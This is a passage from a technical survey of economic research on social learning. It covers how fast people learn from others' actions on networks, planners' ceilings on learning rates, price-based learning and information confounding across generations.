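The true learning rate could be lower than these limits, since people can also be wrong without a lasting consensus. It can't be lower than the autarky rate, because anyone can ignore the others and learn alone. In 2025, Brandl listed as an open problem whether any equilibrium on any network lets everyone learn faster than they would alone.

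### The first few periods

A limit on the long-run learning rate matters little when a large group has a head start like that of the 101 people above. Harel and colleagues therefore also consider groups whose total information does not increase with size. Each signal is a measurement centred on +1 or −1, with variance equal to the number of people. Sharing all the signals from one period would then be as informative as one measurement with variance 1, whatever the group's size.

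In the simulations, a person in a group of 40 or 100 is wrong in period 10 about 14 percent of the time, compared with 0.07 percent if signals were public. By period 30, three people who share their signals do better than 40 who see only actions, and five do better than 100. When someone chooses the wrong action, her own signals favour the right one 57 percent of the time.

They also prove that as such a group grows, the probability that everyone follows the first period's majority through any fixed later period approaches one. In a large group, that majority is right about 79 percent of the time. If people shared their signals, they would be right 84 percent of the time after one period and 99.9 percent after ten.

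The first round of actions gives everyone substantial evidence, while each person's own later signals are very weak. As the group grows, the chance that any one person gets a signal strong enough to overrule the majority falls so quickly that the extra people don't make up for it. Nearly all the information that arrives after the first period is lost, at least for a while.

### Watching without being watched

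People learn faster from others who don't watch them back. Harel and colleagues compare two people who see each other's actions with a pair in which only the first sees the second's actions. With Gaussian signals, the first person in the one-way case learns as fast as if she saw 9/16 of the second person's signals, or 1.56 times as fast as she would alone. If both watch each other, neither can learn more than 1.37 times as fast as they would alone.

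The difference arises because the second person's actions depend only on her own evidence if she sees nobody, but also reflect the first person's earlier actions if she watches him. In that case, he partly gets his own information back from her.

If one person observes n − 1 others who observe nobody, the observer's learning rate grows in proportion to n − 1. Choices between just two actions can therefore convey a great deal of information in the long run, as long as the people making them stay independent. But those people still learn only at the autarky rate.

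### Any network and any patience

The calculation of the rising bar works only if everyone sees everyone else, because each person must know exactly what the others have seen. People must also be myopic, because someone who cares about her own future might choose an action she thinks is wrong, hoping that the others' responses will reveal more of their information.

*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) drops both assumptions. It allows any strongly connected network and any discount factor (the weight a person gives to her own payoff in the next period) below one, but it requires bounded signals. In every equilibrium, the learning rate is at most twice the log-likelihood ratio of the strongest possible signal, however many people there are.

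When signals have accuracy 0.9, the strongest log-likelihood ratio is log 9, or 2.2, so the limit on the learning rate is 4.4. A lone person learns at a rate of 0.51, and nine people who share their signals learn at 4.6. A network of 1,000 people who see only actions therefore learns more slowly than nine people who share their signals, and it wastes at least 99 percent of its information.

This limit is more general but looser. At accuracy 0.75 it is 2.2, about 15 times the autarky rate and four times the 0.549 that applies when myopic people all see one another.

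#### Copying a neighbour

The proof begins with the imitation principle. Someone who sees a neighbour can always copy her, so a myopic person is at least as likely to be right in this period as her neighbour was in the last one.

A patient person might accept some mistakes now in exchange for information later, so the principle needs adjusting. Let x be her chance of being wrong in some period and y her neighbour's chance of having been wrong in the period before. Even if she makes no mistakes afterwards, the current period alone costs her (1 − δ)x, measured as a share of her total future payoff. Copying that one action of her neighbour's forever would cost her y. In equilibrium she can't gain by switching to the second plan, so

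x ≤ y / (1 − δ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, she can be at most 100 times as likely to err as her neighbour was. This factor is constant while the chance of a mistake falls exponentially, so it delays her but does not lower her learning rate. At a rate of 0.144, it takes about 32 periods to make up a factor of 100.

Everyone therefore learns at least as fast as each of their neighbours. In a strongly connected network, a path of observation leads from every person to every other, so everyone must learn at the same rate, whether they observe one person or 500.

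#### Social and private evidence

Huang and colleagues then split a person's log odds into two parts. The social part is what an outsider would conclude from her actions and those of her neighbours, and the private part is what her own signals add.

At accuracy 0.9, the private part is at most 4.4t in either direction after t periods. Each signal contributes at most 2.2 directly. The outsider may also have drawn misleading conclusions about her signals from her past actions, and correcting these can add at most another 2.2 per signal.

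If everyone learns at rate r, the social part must eventually grow by at least r per period in favour of the true state, because an outsider who sees someone's actions could copy them and be right just as often.

Suppose people learned at a rate of 5. The social part would grow by at least 5 per period, and private evidence could offset at most 4.4 of that. Eventually, the social part would outweigh any evidence from a person's own signals. Everyone would then act on the social part alone, so an outsider who could see every action could predict the next one. She would learn nothing more, and her chance of being wrong would stop falling before it reached zero. Because she could copy any member of the group, the members' chance of being wrong couldn't reach zero either. This contradicts the assumption that they learn at a rate of 5.

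#### Why patience makes no difference to the limit

The last step assumes that people choose the action their evidence favours. Patient people sometimes don't, but only while they are unsure. Suppose a person's odds on H are above 1/(1 − δ), which is 100 to 1 when δ is 0.99. Choosing H forever is then better than choosing L once, even if choosing L would make her certain of the state from the next period on. Her own signals eventually move her odds past this threshold for good, so from some period on she acts as a myopic person would.

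Altruistic people in a queue fail to learn the truth for a similar reason, but people here still learn because each keeps receiving her own signals.

A very patient person may take a long time to become confident enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how long it takes before the limit affects what patient people do.

### Ten periods on a line

For myopic people, Huang and colleagues calculate the early periods on one simple network, a long line in which each person sees only the neighbour on either side. By period 10, up to 100 signals can have influenced a person's action, ten of her own and 90 that could have reached her from person to person. Checking every combination would mean considering about 10^30 cases. They avoid this by using the fact that, given the state and a person's own actions, what happens on her left is independent of what happens on her right.

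They compare the result with a group of five people who share their signals, as if each person on the line could see the signals of the two people nearest to her on each side. At every signal accuracy they tested between 0.6 and 0.9, people on the line do worse than this group in each of the first ten periods, and making the line longer doesn't change this. In period 10, a person on the line whose action could reflect 100 signals is more likely to be wrong than someone who sees 50 signals directly.

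The chance of a mistake also falls roughly exponentially from very early, and the limit holds from the second period. This makes it less likely that the theorem applies only in the distant future. But ten periods on a line network are weak evidence about denser networks, where a large group can learn a great deal from the first round of actions.

### Networks without a path back

Someone who observes others without being observed may learn faster than the limit. Like the single observer above, she can learn arbitrarily fast if she observes enough people who observe nobody. But Huang and colleagues show that in any finite network, at least one person learns no faster than the limit. This is because every such network contains a strongly connected group, possibly a single person, whose members observe nobody outside it, and the theorem applies to that group.

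The limit applies to everyone in an endless line where each person sees only the one ahead. It also holds if neighbours see each other only occasionally, such as on a random day each week, as long as the gaps between observations have a fixed maximum length.

### Incentives enter at every step

Both results compare people who act for themselves with people who share their signals. This mixes the loss from incentives with the loss from being unable to share information, as Angeletos and Pavan warned such comparisons do.

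The proofs can't separate the effects of incentives and information, because they rely on people choosing what is best for themselves. The rising bar is the amount of evidence a self-interested person needs before she goes against the consensus. In the proof for general networks, people learn at equal rates because nobody passes up a profitable chance to copy a neighbour, and information stops flowing because nobody follows her own signals against stronger social evidence. A planner could order people to pass up those chances and follow their own signals.

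Requiring everyone to follow their latest signal in every tenth period would not help. These actions would reveal a lot, but a quarter of them would be wrong however late the period, so the learning rate would be zero by the definition above. A subtler plan might have people reveal their signals while taking fewer wrong actions, and neither proof rules this out.

Some evidence suggests that incentives cause part of the loss. Harel and colleagues simulated 40 people who overestimate the precision of their own signals and know that the others do the same. People who treat their signals as twice as precise as they are make slightly more mistakes in the second period than people who weigh the evidence correctly (21.8 percent versus 21.7 percent). From the third period on they make fewer, because their actions reveal more. By period 10 they are wrong about 9 percent of the time, compared with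 13 percent for the others. In period 30, overconfidence still helps unless people overestimate their precision by a factor of about four or more.

As with people in a queue who underrate each other, a planner could get the same improvement by ordering correctly informed people to behave this way. So at least some of the early mistakes come from incentives. The simulations don't show whether the long-run rate also improves. Harel and colleagues conjecture that it does for a suitable degree of overconfidence, but they could calculate only how long a wrong consensus lasts, not how often people are wrong overall.

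They also left open what a forward-looking planner should do, and wrote that they did not see how to approach the problem. Huang and colleagues added that nobody knew how a planner could beat the autarky rate, even when everyone sees everyone else. Answering these questions requires an argument that does not rely on self-interest, like the one behind Brandl's ceiling of 0.549, which holds for any strategies.

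## Repeated decisions under a planner who dictates every strategy

Brandl found an argument that doesn't rely on self-interest. In *The Social Learning Barrier* (working paper, April 2025; forthcoming in *Econometrica*), a planner dictates a complete strategy for each person. The setting is otherwise the same as before.

### The ceiling

Theorem 1 covers any number of people, any network and any strategies. It states that at least one person learns no faster than

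min over pairs of states (θ, θ′) of [max over people i of E(ℓ)]

where ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio of person i's signal for θ over θ′, and the average is taken when θ is the true state. With two states and identical signals, this is the average amount of evidence that one signal gives for the truth. For binary signals of accuracy p it equals (2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p)), which at 0.75 is the same 0.549 that limits myopic people who all see one another.

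If signals are more informative in one state than in the other, the less informative state determines the ceiling. If people's signals differ in quality, the best-informed person determines it. For a crowd with signals of accuracy 0.75, the ceiling is 0.549. Adding one expert with signals of accuracy 0.9 would raise it to 1.76, while adding another million people with signals of accuracy 0.75 would not raise it.

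For any rate above the ceiling, there are infinitely many periods in which the slowest learner's chance of a mistake is higher than that rate would allow. She may still do better in other periods.

### Why dissent has to be rare

Suppose the state is L but everyone has been choosing H. The group recovers only if someone eventually chooses L, and her only new evidence for doing so is her own signals. In state L, about three quarters of those signals will be l, so the plan must let her choose L after seeing such a sequence.

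Such sequences also occur by chance in state H, where choosing L is a mistake. In 20 periods, a person in state H gets 15 or more l signals about four times in a million, and over longer stretches this chance falls exponentially at rate 0.549 per period. A plan that lets people escape from a wrong consensus therefore makes them leave a right one at least that often. A group of 1,000 could divide the dissent so that each person did a thousandth of it, but that constant factor wouldn't change the exponential rate.

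Brandl first proves a weaker version, in which people's signals are independent and the ceiling is twice the strongest possible log-likelihood ratio, or 2.2 in the running example. Huang and colleagues had derived the same ceiling for people who act in their own interest. A planner can always tell people to ignore what they see, so a ceiling that holds when everyone sees everyone holds for every other network too.

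Suppose everyone learned faster than 2.2 by some margin ε. In state H, each person's chance of choosing L would then fall so quickly that the sum of these chances over all people and all late periods would be tiny. So after some late period T and some history of actions up to T, in state H everyone would choose H forever with probability at least one half.

Now consider the signal sequences that would make one person the first to break this run, in some period t after T. Until then she has seen the others only follow the run, so whether she breaks it depends only on her own signals. Whatever those signals are, the others keep to the run with probability at least one half. In state H, these sequences are therefore at most twice as likely as a mistake by her in period t, so their probability is below about 2e^(−(2.2 + ε)t).

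The same sequences are more likely in state L, but only by a limited factor. Each signal is at most three times as likely in one state as in the other, so t signals contribute a factor of at most 3^t. The history up to T also limits which signals she could have received, and allowing for that contributes another factor of at most 3^T. The product is less than 9^t, or e^(2.2t), so her chance of breaking the run in state L is below about 2e^(−εt).

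If T is late enough, these chances add up to less than one half over all people and all later periods. Then, with positive probability in state L, the group reaches this history and everyone chooses H forever. Their chance of a mistake would never fall to zero, which contradicts the assumption that they learn at a rate above 2.2.

Brandl gets from 2.2 down to 0.549 by dropping the extreme cases. The factor 3^t allows for a person who gets only l signals, which hardly ever happens even in state L. In that state, with probability at least one half, everyone's evidence stays close to its usual growth of 0.549 per period, and such a sequence is only about e^(0.549t) times as likely in L as in H. Brandl also considers only opening signals of roughly known strength, which removes the extra factor of 3^T.

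The full theorem allows people's signals in the same period to be correlated. This makes the proof harder, because a sequence that would lead one person to dissent might be quite common in state H if it mostly occurs when somebody else has already dissented. Brandl shows that such a sequence makes another person's dissent likely. Dissent by anyone is very rare in state H, so the sequence must be very rare too.

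### A rule that nearly reaches the ceiling

A planner can bring everyone's learning rate as close to the ceiling as desired on any strongly connected network, if there are enough people and their signals are independent and equally good (Theorem 2). When everyone sees everyone else, the planner can do this with a rule based on each person's own signals and the last period's actions. A person whose own signals clearly favour one state chooses the action for that state, and otherwise she chooses whatever most people chose in the last period.

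"Clearly" means her evidence is nearly as strong as it would typically be if that state were true. In the running example, about 75 percent of her signals should be right, so the planner might set the threshold at 70 percent.

She can then be wrong in two ways. At least 70 percent of her signals may have been misleading, and the chance of that falls at rate 0.446. Or she may have followed a wrong majority, which requires at least half the group to have lacked clear evidence for the right action. The chance that one person lacks it falls at a rate of only 0.0064, because 70 percent is so close to 75. But the signals are independent, so the chance that half of 140 people lack it falls 70 times as fast, at 0.448, which is slightly faster than the chance that her own signals mislead her.

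The table gives the result for other bars, with a group size that is large enough for the rule to work.

| Share of her signals that must agree | Group size | Everyone's learning rate | Multiple of autarky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 | 0.274 | 1.9 |
| 65% | 29 | 0.354 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 140 | 0.446 | 3.1 |
| 74% | 4,000 | 0.528 | 3.7 |

A person on her own has to act even when her evidence is weak, and weak evidence is often misleading. Under the rule, she follows the majority when her evidence is weak and follows her own evidence only when it is very unlikely to be wrong. Requiring stronger evidence makes the decisions she makes on her own safer, but fewer people then have strong enough evidence, so the group must be larger to keep the majority reliable.

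The rule does badly in the early periods. In a group of 140 with the bar at 70 percent, one person in 16 gets two wrong signals in a row and must act on them in the second period, even though the majority of first choices is wrong in only about one in eight billion groups. After the first period, the rule causes about 24 mistakes in this group, whereas selfish people would make practically none.

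The planner can avoid these mistakes by letting everyone follow the first majority for 50 periods before starting the rule, because a fixed delay doesn't affect the learning rate. But for this group, the theorems then concern differences between chances that are already below one in a billion. The theorems matter much sooner when signals are weak or groups are small.

On sparse networks, people must also relay one another's choices. In Brandl's scheme, they apply the rule only in occasional voting periods. Between these periods, they copy earlier votes in a preset order until everyone knows how everyone voted. With n people, each cycle takes 1 + n(n − 2) periods, or 19,321 periods for 140 people. By then, someone learning alone would have less than one chance in 10^1,200 of being wrong. So for sparse networks, the theorem shows what is possible in principle, but the scheme is not practical.

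### Why people would not follow the rule

In a group of 1,000 with the bar at 70 percent, suppose that after 100 periods one person has 70 l signals and 30 h signals, and the other 999 all chose H in the last period. Under the rule, she must choose L. But the chance that such a large majority is wrong falls at a rate of at least 3.2, so after 100 periods it is far smaller than the chance that her own signals point the wrong way. She would do better to copy the majority, and if she always did so, she would learn at least seven times as fast as the rule allows.

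If everyone did the same, actions would reveal no new signals, the majority would never change, and the chance of a mistake would stop falling. The rule works only because each person sometimes takes an action that is probably wrong in order to give the others information. The proof of the ceiling does not involve incentives, but self-interested people would not get close to the ceiling this way, because they would not follow the rule.

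### How much the planner can gain

The planner's ceiling is never more than about four times the autarky rate for binary signals.

| Signal accuracy | Autarky rate | Planner's ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.020 | 3.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 3.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.549 | 3.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 1.76 | 3.44 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 4.50 | 2.79 |

The ratio of the ceiling to the autarky rate approaches 4 as signals get weaker. With accuracy ½ + x and x small, log(p/(1 − p)) is close to 4x, so the ceiling is close to 2x × 4x = 8x², while the autarky rate, −½ log(1 − 4x²), is close to 2x². As accuracy approaches 1, the ratio falls towards 2.

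Brandl's proofs assume bounded signals, but the same expression can be calculated for Gaussian signals, where the ratio is exactly 4. The limit that Harel and colleagues found for a lasting wrong consensus among myopic people rises towards the same value as the group grows. This doesn't seem to be a coincidence, since the average evidence in a signal also limits how fast the evidence needed to dissent can grow.

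Theorem 1 also gives a tighter limit on how fast people learn in equilibrium. Self-interested people on a strongly connected network all learn at the same rate, so Brandl's Corollary 1 lowers the limit on that rate from 2.2 to 0.549 at signal accuracy 0.75, and from 4.4 to 1.76 at accuracy 0.9. These limits hold for any such network, however patient people are. A thousand such people with signals of accuracy 0.9 learn more slowly than four who share their signals, so by this measure they waste at least 99.6 percent of their information.

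In a group of 1,000 with signals of accuracy 0.75, people who shared their signals would learn at a rate of 144. Under the best plan, the slowest learner reaches a rate of at most 0.549, and the equilibrium rate lies between the autarky rate of 0.144 and that ceiling. Cutting the chance of a mistake by a factor of 1,000 takes 48 periods at the autarky rate, 12.6 at the planner's ceiling, and a twentieth of a period with public signals.

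Having to communicate through actions therefore slows the slowest learner by a factor of about 260, and incentives slow her by a further factor of at most 3.8. Brandl concludes that the limit comes from a tradeoff between choosing well and revealing information, "rather than strategic considerations". For this objective and a large group, that tradeoff does explain nearly all of the loss. But learning almost four times more slowly could still matter to the people concerned, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of that slowdown self-interest causes.

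### A minority that reveals its signals

The argument that incentives do not limit learning is weaker if the planner has a different objective. If the planner makes half the people always follow their latest signal, the other half can learn at a rate of at least n/2 times the autarky rate. In a group of 1,000, that is a learning rate of at least 72.

Fewer than half the group need to reveal their signals. Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 do so, and signals have accuracy 0.75. The other 950 then learn at a rate of at least 7.3, which is 13 times the ceiling, and by the second period they are wrong less than 0.01 percent of the time. The 50 who reveal their signals are wrong a quarter of the time, so about 12.5 people, or 1.25 percent of the group, choose wrongly in each period.

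The 1.25 percent error rate never falls, however. A person who learns alone is wrong 1.24 percent of the time in period 17 and less often later, so from then on 1,000 people learning alone would make fewer mistakes than this group. No other plan could make the average error rate fall faster than the ceiling in the long run either. In a group of a given size, the slowest learner's error rate has a fixed weight in the average, so the average can't shrink faster than her error rate does.

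Permanent revealers are also unnecessary when signals are this strong and everyone observes everyone else, because the first round of selfish choices already gives everyone the information they need.

The result is different when the first round leaves real doubt, as in the large groups that Harel and colleagues studied, where total information per period doesn't grow with group size. Myopic people in these groups almost certainly keep following the first round's majority, which is wrong 21 percent of the time.

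Suppose a planner orders one person in 20 to keep following her latest signal after the first period, and everyone else to go with the majority of the signals revealed so far. A single signal is now so weak that the people following their own signals are wrong almost half the time, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the group's average error rate. The share of people who choose wrongly, averaged over possible outcomes, is then as follows:

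| Period | Everyone acts for herself | One person in 20 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 23% |
| 10 | 21% | 19% |
| 50 | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 21% | 5% |
| 200 | 21% | 3% |

From the fifth period on, the group with revealers does better, and by period 100 it makes less than a quarter as many mistakes. The planner needs only people who are willing to ignore a majority that is more reliable than they are, not a new channel of communication. Most of the mistakes that selfish people make in period 100 therefore come from incentives. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, which is about a group of fixed size over unlimited time, because the comparison here is for a large group at a fixed time.

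The choice of objective also explains why Brandl and colleagues name incentives as the key obstacle in the queue, while Brandl's own paper finds that they are not the obstacle when people decide repeatedly. In the queue, the goal is a finite expected number of mistakes, and with unbounded signals a dictating planner can reach it even when selfish people can't. People who decide repeatedly already meet that goal, since in the running example someone who learns entirely alone makes an average of 1.5 mistakes in her whole life. They fall short only of the much more demanding standard that learning should speed up in proportion to the number of people.

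### Can any equilibrium beat autarky?

Nobody has found an equilibrium in which everyone learns faster than they would alone, or proved that none exists. Brandl expects that settling the question will take either new ideas about how people learn in equilibrium or an explicit example of such an equilibrium.

Someone who watches others without being watched can learn faster than she would alone, but the people she watches may gain nothing. It is hard to find an equilibrium in which information flows in every direction and helps everyone in the long run. If none exists, incentives reduce the slowest learner's speed in a large group by a factor of 3.8 when signal accuracy is 0.75, and by a factor close to 4 when signals are weak.

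Brandl suggests that a mediator might help. The mediator would see everyone's actions but not their signals, and would send each person a private message. The mediator could reward someone who departed from the consensus by showing her more people's actions in later periods, which would give her a reason to act on her own signals. Choosing who sees whom is a special case of such mediation.

Such rewards have limited power, though, because even a patient person eventually becomes too sure of the state to risk a mistake for more information. After that, the mediator can affect her choices only through her beliefs, so any long-run gain would have to come from deciding what to show people and when, not from promising to reward dissent.

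### When the ceiling disappears

Theorem 1 fails when each state has two equally good actions and people use the choice between them to announce their binary signals. Brandl adds that this behavior is an equilibrium if everyone sees everyone else's actions, so n selfish people learn n times as fast as one person alone. Similarly, in an earlier result by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, people who can send free messages do as well as if they saw one another's payoffs.

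The theorem fails only if the two actions are exactly equal. If one is worse by even a penny, the theorem applies again, because every choice except the best one counts as a mistake, however small the loss. But a planner who cared about payoffs could let people keep using the slightly worse action to convey information. They would lose at most a penny each time and learn as fast as if their signals were public. So when actions are close substitutes, a low ceiling on the learning rate doesn't mean that people lose much.

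Some patterns of correlation between signals also remove the ceiling. In one of Brandl's examples, three people have signals of accuracy 2/3, and exactly two of the three signals are right in every period. If each person follows her signal in the first period, the majority is right, and everyone knows the state from then on. A person alone can also learn the state from her first three signals if exactly two of them are sure to be right.

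The theorem rules these cases out by requiring that signals be independent from one period to the next and that no combination of them ever exclude a state. A small change to the example satisfies both requirements. Suppose that in each period the three signals are independent of one another with probability one in a million, and otherwise exactly two are right. Three people who shared these signals would learn at a rate of about 7. If they saw only actions, the slowest learner's rate couldn't exceed 0.231, the ceiling for signals with accuracy 2/3.

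The first round of actions would still make them almost certain of the state. But a small chance would remain that two of the signals were wrong. To keep reducing that chance, they would have to keep revealing signals, which brings back the tradeoff behind Theorem 1.

Letting people see their neighbours' signals as well as their actions raises the ceiling on learning speed but doesn't remove it, unless neighbourhoods grow with the group. In equilibrium on a strongly connected network, nobody then learns faster than the original ceiling multiplied by the size of the largest neighbourhood, counting the person herself (Brandl, Corollary 2). On a line where each person sees the neighbour on either side, the largest neighbourhood has three people, so the new ceiling is three times 0.549, or 1.65. However long the line is, people on it learn more slowly than 12 people who share all their signals.

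The proof treats all the signals that a person sees as one large signal of her own. Neighbours see some of the same signals, so these large signals are correlated, which is why Brandl needed a theorem that allows for correlation. The same step works for a dictating planner, but the limit then applies only to the slowest learner. Neighbours can see a signal directly, but it can reach people further away only through someone's choice of action, where the original tradeoff applies.

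## Finely graded actions, noisy observation and shared sources

With only two actions, people cannot show how sure they are. Suppose instead that each person reports the exact probability she gives to state H, and loses the square of the distance between that number and the truth. Bob's report then combines Ann's signal with his own, and Carol's combines both of their signals with hers. Dan can learn everything the people ahead of him knew from Carol's report alone. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) shows that with Gaussian signals, people acting for themselves lose no information if each sees the person directly ahead of her.

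A planner cannot improve on that outcome. But information can still be lost if people observe actions with noise or can't see the sources their neighbours share.

### Prices as blurred averages

In *How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?*, Vives (1993) studied a market in which prices reveal an unknown value only through people's actions. For example, the unknown value might be how much damage firms' pollution does. Each firm's output reflects its own estimate of the damage, and the price reflects total output plus random shocks.

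In *Learning from others and herding*, Vives (2009) reduces this to a pure prediction problem. The state is now a number θ. In every period, a large new generation tries to guess it, and each person loses the square of her error. She has a private signal and sees the average guess of every earlier generation, with a separate shock added to each average.

The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. Let s be the precision of a private signal, τ the precision of the public information and n the precision of the shocks, so that a high n means little noise. Each person gives her own signal the weight

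a = s / (s + τ)

and gives the public estimate the rest. Individual errors cancel out in a large generation, so the new part of the average guess is aθ plus the shock. Dividing by a gives θ plus a shock that is 1/a times as large, which has precision na². Public precision therefore rises in each period by

na² = ns² / (s + τ)²

When τ is large, this is close to ns²/τ². A rise of that size increases τ³ by about 3ns², which is the same in every period, so

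τ ≈ (3ns²t)^(1/3)

If s, n and the initial τ are all 1, public information is about as precise as 13 private signals after 1,000 periods and 143 after a million. Reaching ten times the precision takes 1,000 times as long. Less noise raises the constant that multiplies the cube root of t, but precision still grows with the cube root.

Vives calls this learning self-correcting. As public information becomes more precise, people rely less on their own signals, so their guesses add less to it. But learning never stops. If the precision of public information stopped rising, people would keep giving their own signals a constant weight, and their guesses would make it rise again.

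The slow growth depends on prices conveying information only through people's choices. If firms are unsure about demand, the price depends directly on the unknown demand, however much they produce, so precision grows in proportion to t.

### A team that counts later generations

Vives (1997), in *Learning from Others*, compared this market with a team whose members follow rules set by a planner. The planner minimises the discounted sum of all generations' losses and may use only linear rules, so its only choice in each period is the weight a.

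A generation's expected loss is

a²/s + (1 − a)²/τ

where the first term comes from errors in private signals and the second from errors in the public estimate. Selfish people choose the weight that minimises this sum. Near a minimum, a slightly higher weight costs almost nothing, but it gives later generations better information. So for any given τ, the team puts more weight on private signals than selfish people do, and its public information is more precise in every period.

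When the planner discounts the future, the team's precision also grows like t^(1/3), with the same constant, because an extra unit of precision reduces each later generation's loss by only about 1/τ². Incentives therefore explain neither the slow growth nor the constant in this case. With s = n = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the team's weight is roughly 15 percent above the selfish one when τ is 10, but only 0.2 percent above it when τ is 100.

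Incentives still matter in the early periods, which count most for a planner who discounts the future. In one of Vives's examples, also with a discount factor of 0.95, the market's relative welfare loss is around 25 percent.

The market can also do worse when people start out knowing more. Suppose s is 1 and n is 10. If initial public precision is 0.1, people rely heavily on their own signals, and public precision rises to 8.4 in the next period. If public precision starts at 1, it rises only to 3.5. The better-informed first generation makes smaller errors, but by the sixth generation the group that started with less information has the lower total loss. In the team, better initial information always helps.

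### A planner who does not discount

The result changes if the planner cares about how fast losses fall in the long run. Suppose the planner makes the weight shrink like t^(−1/4), more slowly than the t^(−1/3) rate for selfish people. Public precision then grows like t^(1/2), and both parts of the loss shrink like t^(−1/2), compared with only t^(−1/3) for the loss in the market.

No linear plan can achieve a better power in every period. Smaller weights would add too little public precision, and larger ones would let private signals add too much error. The table lists each generation's expected squared error when s, n and the initial τ are all 1 and the planner sets the weight to 0.84 × t^(−1/4).

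| Generation | Each person acts for herself | Planner with slowly falling weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.039 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0069 | 0.0014 |

For this planner, incentives lower the power of t from one half to one third. Noise accounts for the rest of the gap, because without it a single average guess would reveal θ.

### Counting Ann twice

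Dasaratha and He remove the noise and return to two states. People receive Gaussian signals and report their beliefs exactly, so only the network can limit what they learn. Dasaratha and He measure a person's accuracy by the number of independent signals that would make her equally well informed.

Suppose Bob and Carol both see Ann's report, and Dan sees Bob's and Carol's reports but not Ann's. Let A, B and C be the log-likelihood ratios of Ann's, Bob's and Carol's signals. Bob's log odds are A + B and Carol's are A + C. If Dan adds them, he gets 2A + B + C, which counts Ann's signal twice. If he could see Ann's report, he would subtract A and recover all three signals.

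Since he can't, he has to compromise between giving Ann's signal too much weight and giving Bob's and Carol's too little. His best choice is to multiply each report by two thirds. Combining them with his own signal makes him as accurate as someone with 3.67 signals instead of 4. Dasaratha and He call this problem information confounding.

The loss of a third of a signal grows as more people share a source. Suppose 1,000 people see Ann's report, and Dan sees all of their reports but not hers. The noise in their own signals averages out, so the average of their log odds is Ann's evidence plus a fixed amount m in state H, or minus m in state L. Ann's evidence averages m in state H and −m in state L. The average that Dan sees therefore separates the two states by twice as much as Ann's signal does, with the same noise.

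The value of a signal grows with the square of that separation, so the 1,000 reports are worth about four signals. Dan's total, including his own signal, stays below five however many people he sees. If the 1,000 people had not seen Ann, his total would be 1,001 signals.

### Fewer than two signals per generation

The same thing happens repeatedly when people arrive in cohorts, such as junior doctors who learn from the previous year's intake. Suppose that each generation has K people, who see everyone in the generation before and nobody else. The members of a generation share social information worth N signals, and each adds one signal of her own. Someone in the next generation who combines their reports gets social information worth

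K(N + 1)² / (KN + 1)

signals. When N is large, this is close to N + 2 − 1/K. A generation of 100 people therefore adds 1.99 signals, and a generation of a million adds just under two.

Dasaratha and He extend this bound to networks where each person sees only part of the previous generation. If everyone sees d people and every two members of a generation have c of those in common, each generation eventually adds

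1 + (d² − d) / (d² − d + c)

signals. Seeing more people helps and having more of them in common hurts, but the total is always below two. Even when two people share only one direct source, their more distant sources overlap almost completely after enough generations.

Looking further back doesn't help much either. If people see everyone in the last two generations, the third generation can separate all the signals of the first two. But its reports also depend on the first generation, which the fourth cannot see. If people observe any fixed number of past generations, each new generation eventually adds fewer than four signals.

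These networks are very regular, and less regular ones may lose less information. Dasaratha and He calculated that people in the Facebook friendship networks of 100 colleges would aggregate between 26 and 75 percent of the available signals. They leave open whether an irregular pattern of observation between generations could let everyone gain more than two signals per generation.

Sources can also overlap when people see only a summary of the past. Larson (2011) studies people who see a statistic of past actions and therefore can't correct for the influence of earlier actions on later ones. If old actions drop out of the statistic quickly, people can learn as fast as if they pooled their signals. Otherwise, the rate of learning can fall from n to log n, where n is the number of people.

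### What a planner could do on the same network

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Dasaratha and He do not look for the best decision rules a planner could impose, so the bound of two signals can't show whether the network or people's incentives cause the loss.

In the small network with Ann, the planner can do better by having Bob and Carol each give Ann's signal half its proper weight. Their reports then add up to A + B + C, and Dan recovers every signal. This makes Bob and Carol slightly less accurate, with the equivalent of 1.8 signals each instead of 2, but it could be worthwhile if several people like Dan are watching them.

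In the July 2020 version of the paper, Dasaratha and He show that the same idea works more generally, for generations in which everyone sees equally many people, everyone's sources overlap equally, and information can travel from any position to any other. A planner can tell people to put extra weight on their own signals, so that each generation eventually adds nearly K signals. They conclude that the generations structure does not inherently make learning slow.

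When everyone sees the whole previous generation, a simple rule does this. Each person sets her log odds to the average of those she sees, plus her own evidence. Each generation's average then contains all signals so far with equal weight. For K = 100, a person's accuracy, in numbers of signals, is as follows:

| Generation | Each person acts for herself | Planner's rule | All earlier generations' signals are public |
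|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| 12 | 121 | 130 | 1,101 |
| 52 | 201 | 1,791 | 5,101 |

These figures measure only whether a report leans towards the true state. The rule makes people report much less confidence than they should. If everyone else followed it, a selfish person would do best to multiply the average she saw by 100 before adding her own evidence. Her report would be more accurate, but her own signal would barely affect it.

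The planner's rule does badly in the early generations, so someone who cares mostly about those might not want it. In the long run, though, incentives cause nearly all of the loss. Dasaratha and He add that a planner free to use any rule could get close to perfect aggregation in every generation by having people encode their signals in distant decimal places of their reports. This scheme would fail with even the slightest noise.

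### Mentors and silos

A planner who can't dictate reports can still change what people see. Suppose each newcomer sees the previous generation's reports and also learns the private signal of one of its members, whom Dasaratha and He call a mentor. She can subtract that signal from the mentor's report to find what the whole generation had in common, and then work out everyone else's signal. People then aggregate all but a fixed number of the available signals. One extra signal per person is enough to interpret all the other reports, but sharing it requires a channel of communication that the dictating planner does not have.

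Separating people requires no new channel. Suppose a firm has K workers in each generation and one executive who sees all the workers of the previous generation. If each worker sees only her own predecessor, the workers' reports stay independent, so the executive gains K signals per generation while each worker gains one. If every worker saw all the predecessors, each worker and the executive would gain nearly two. Whether separating the workers is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the executive's decisions matter.

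### Following a moving state

Old information causes a further problem when the state keeps changing. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, study people who combine private signals with their neighbours' past estimates. The state follows

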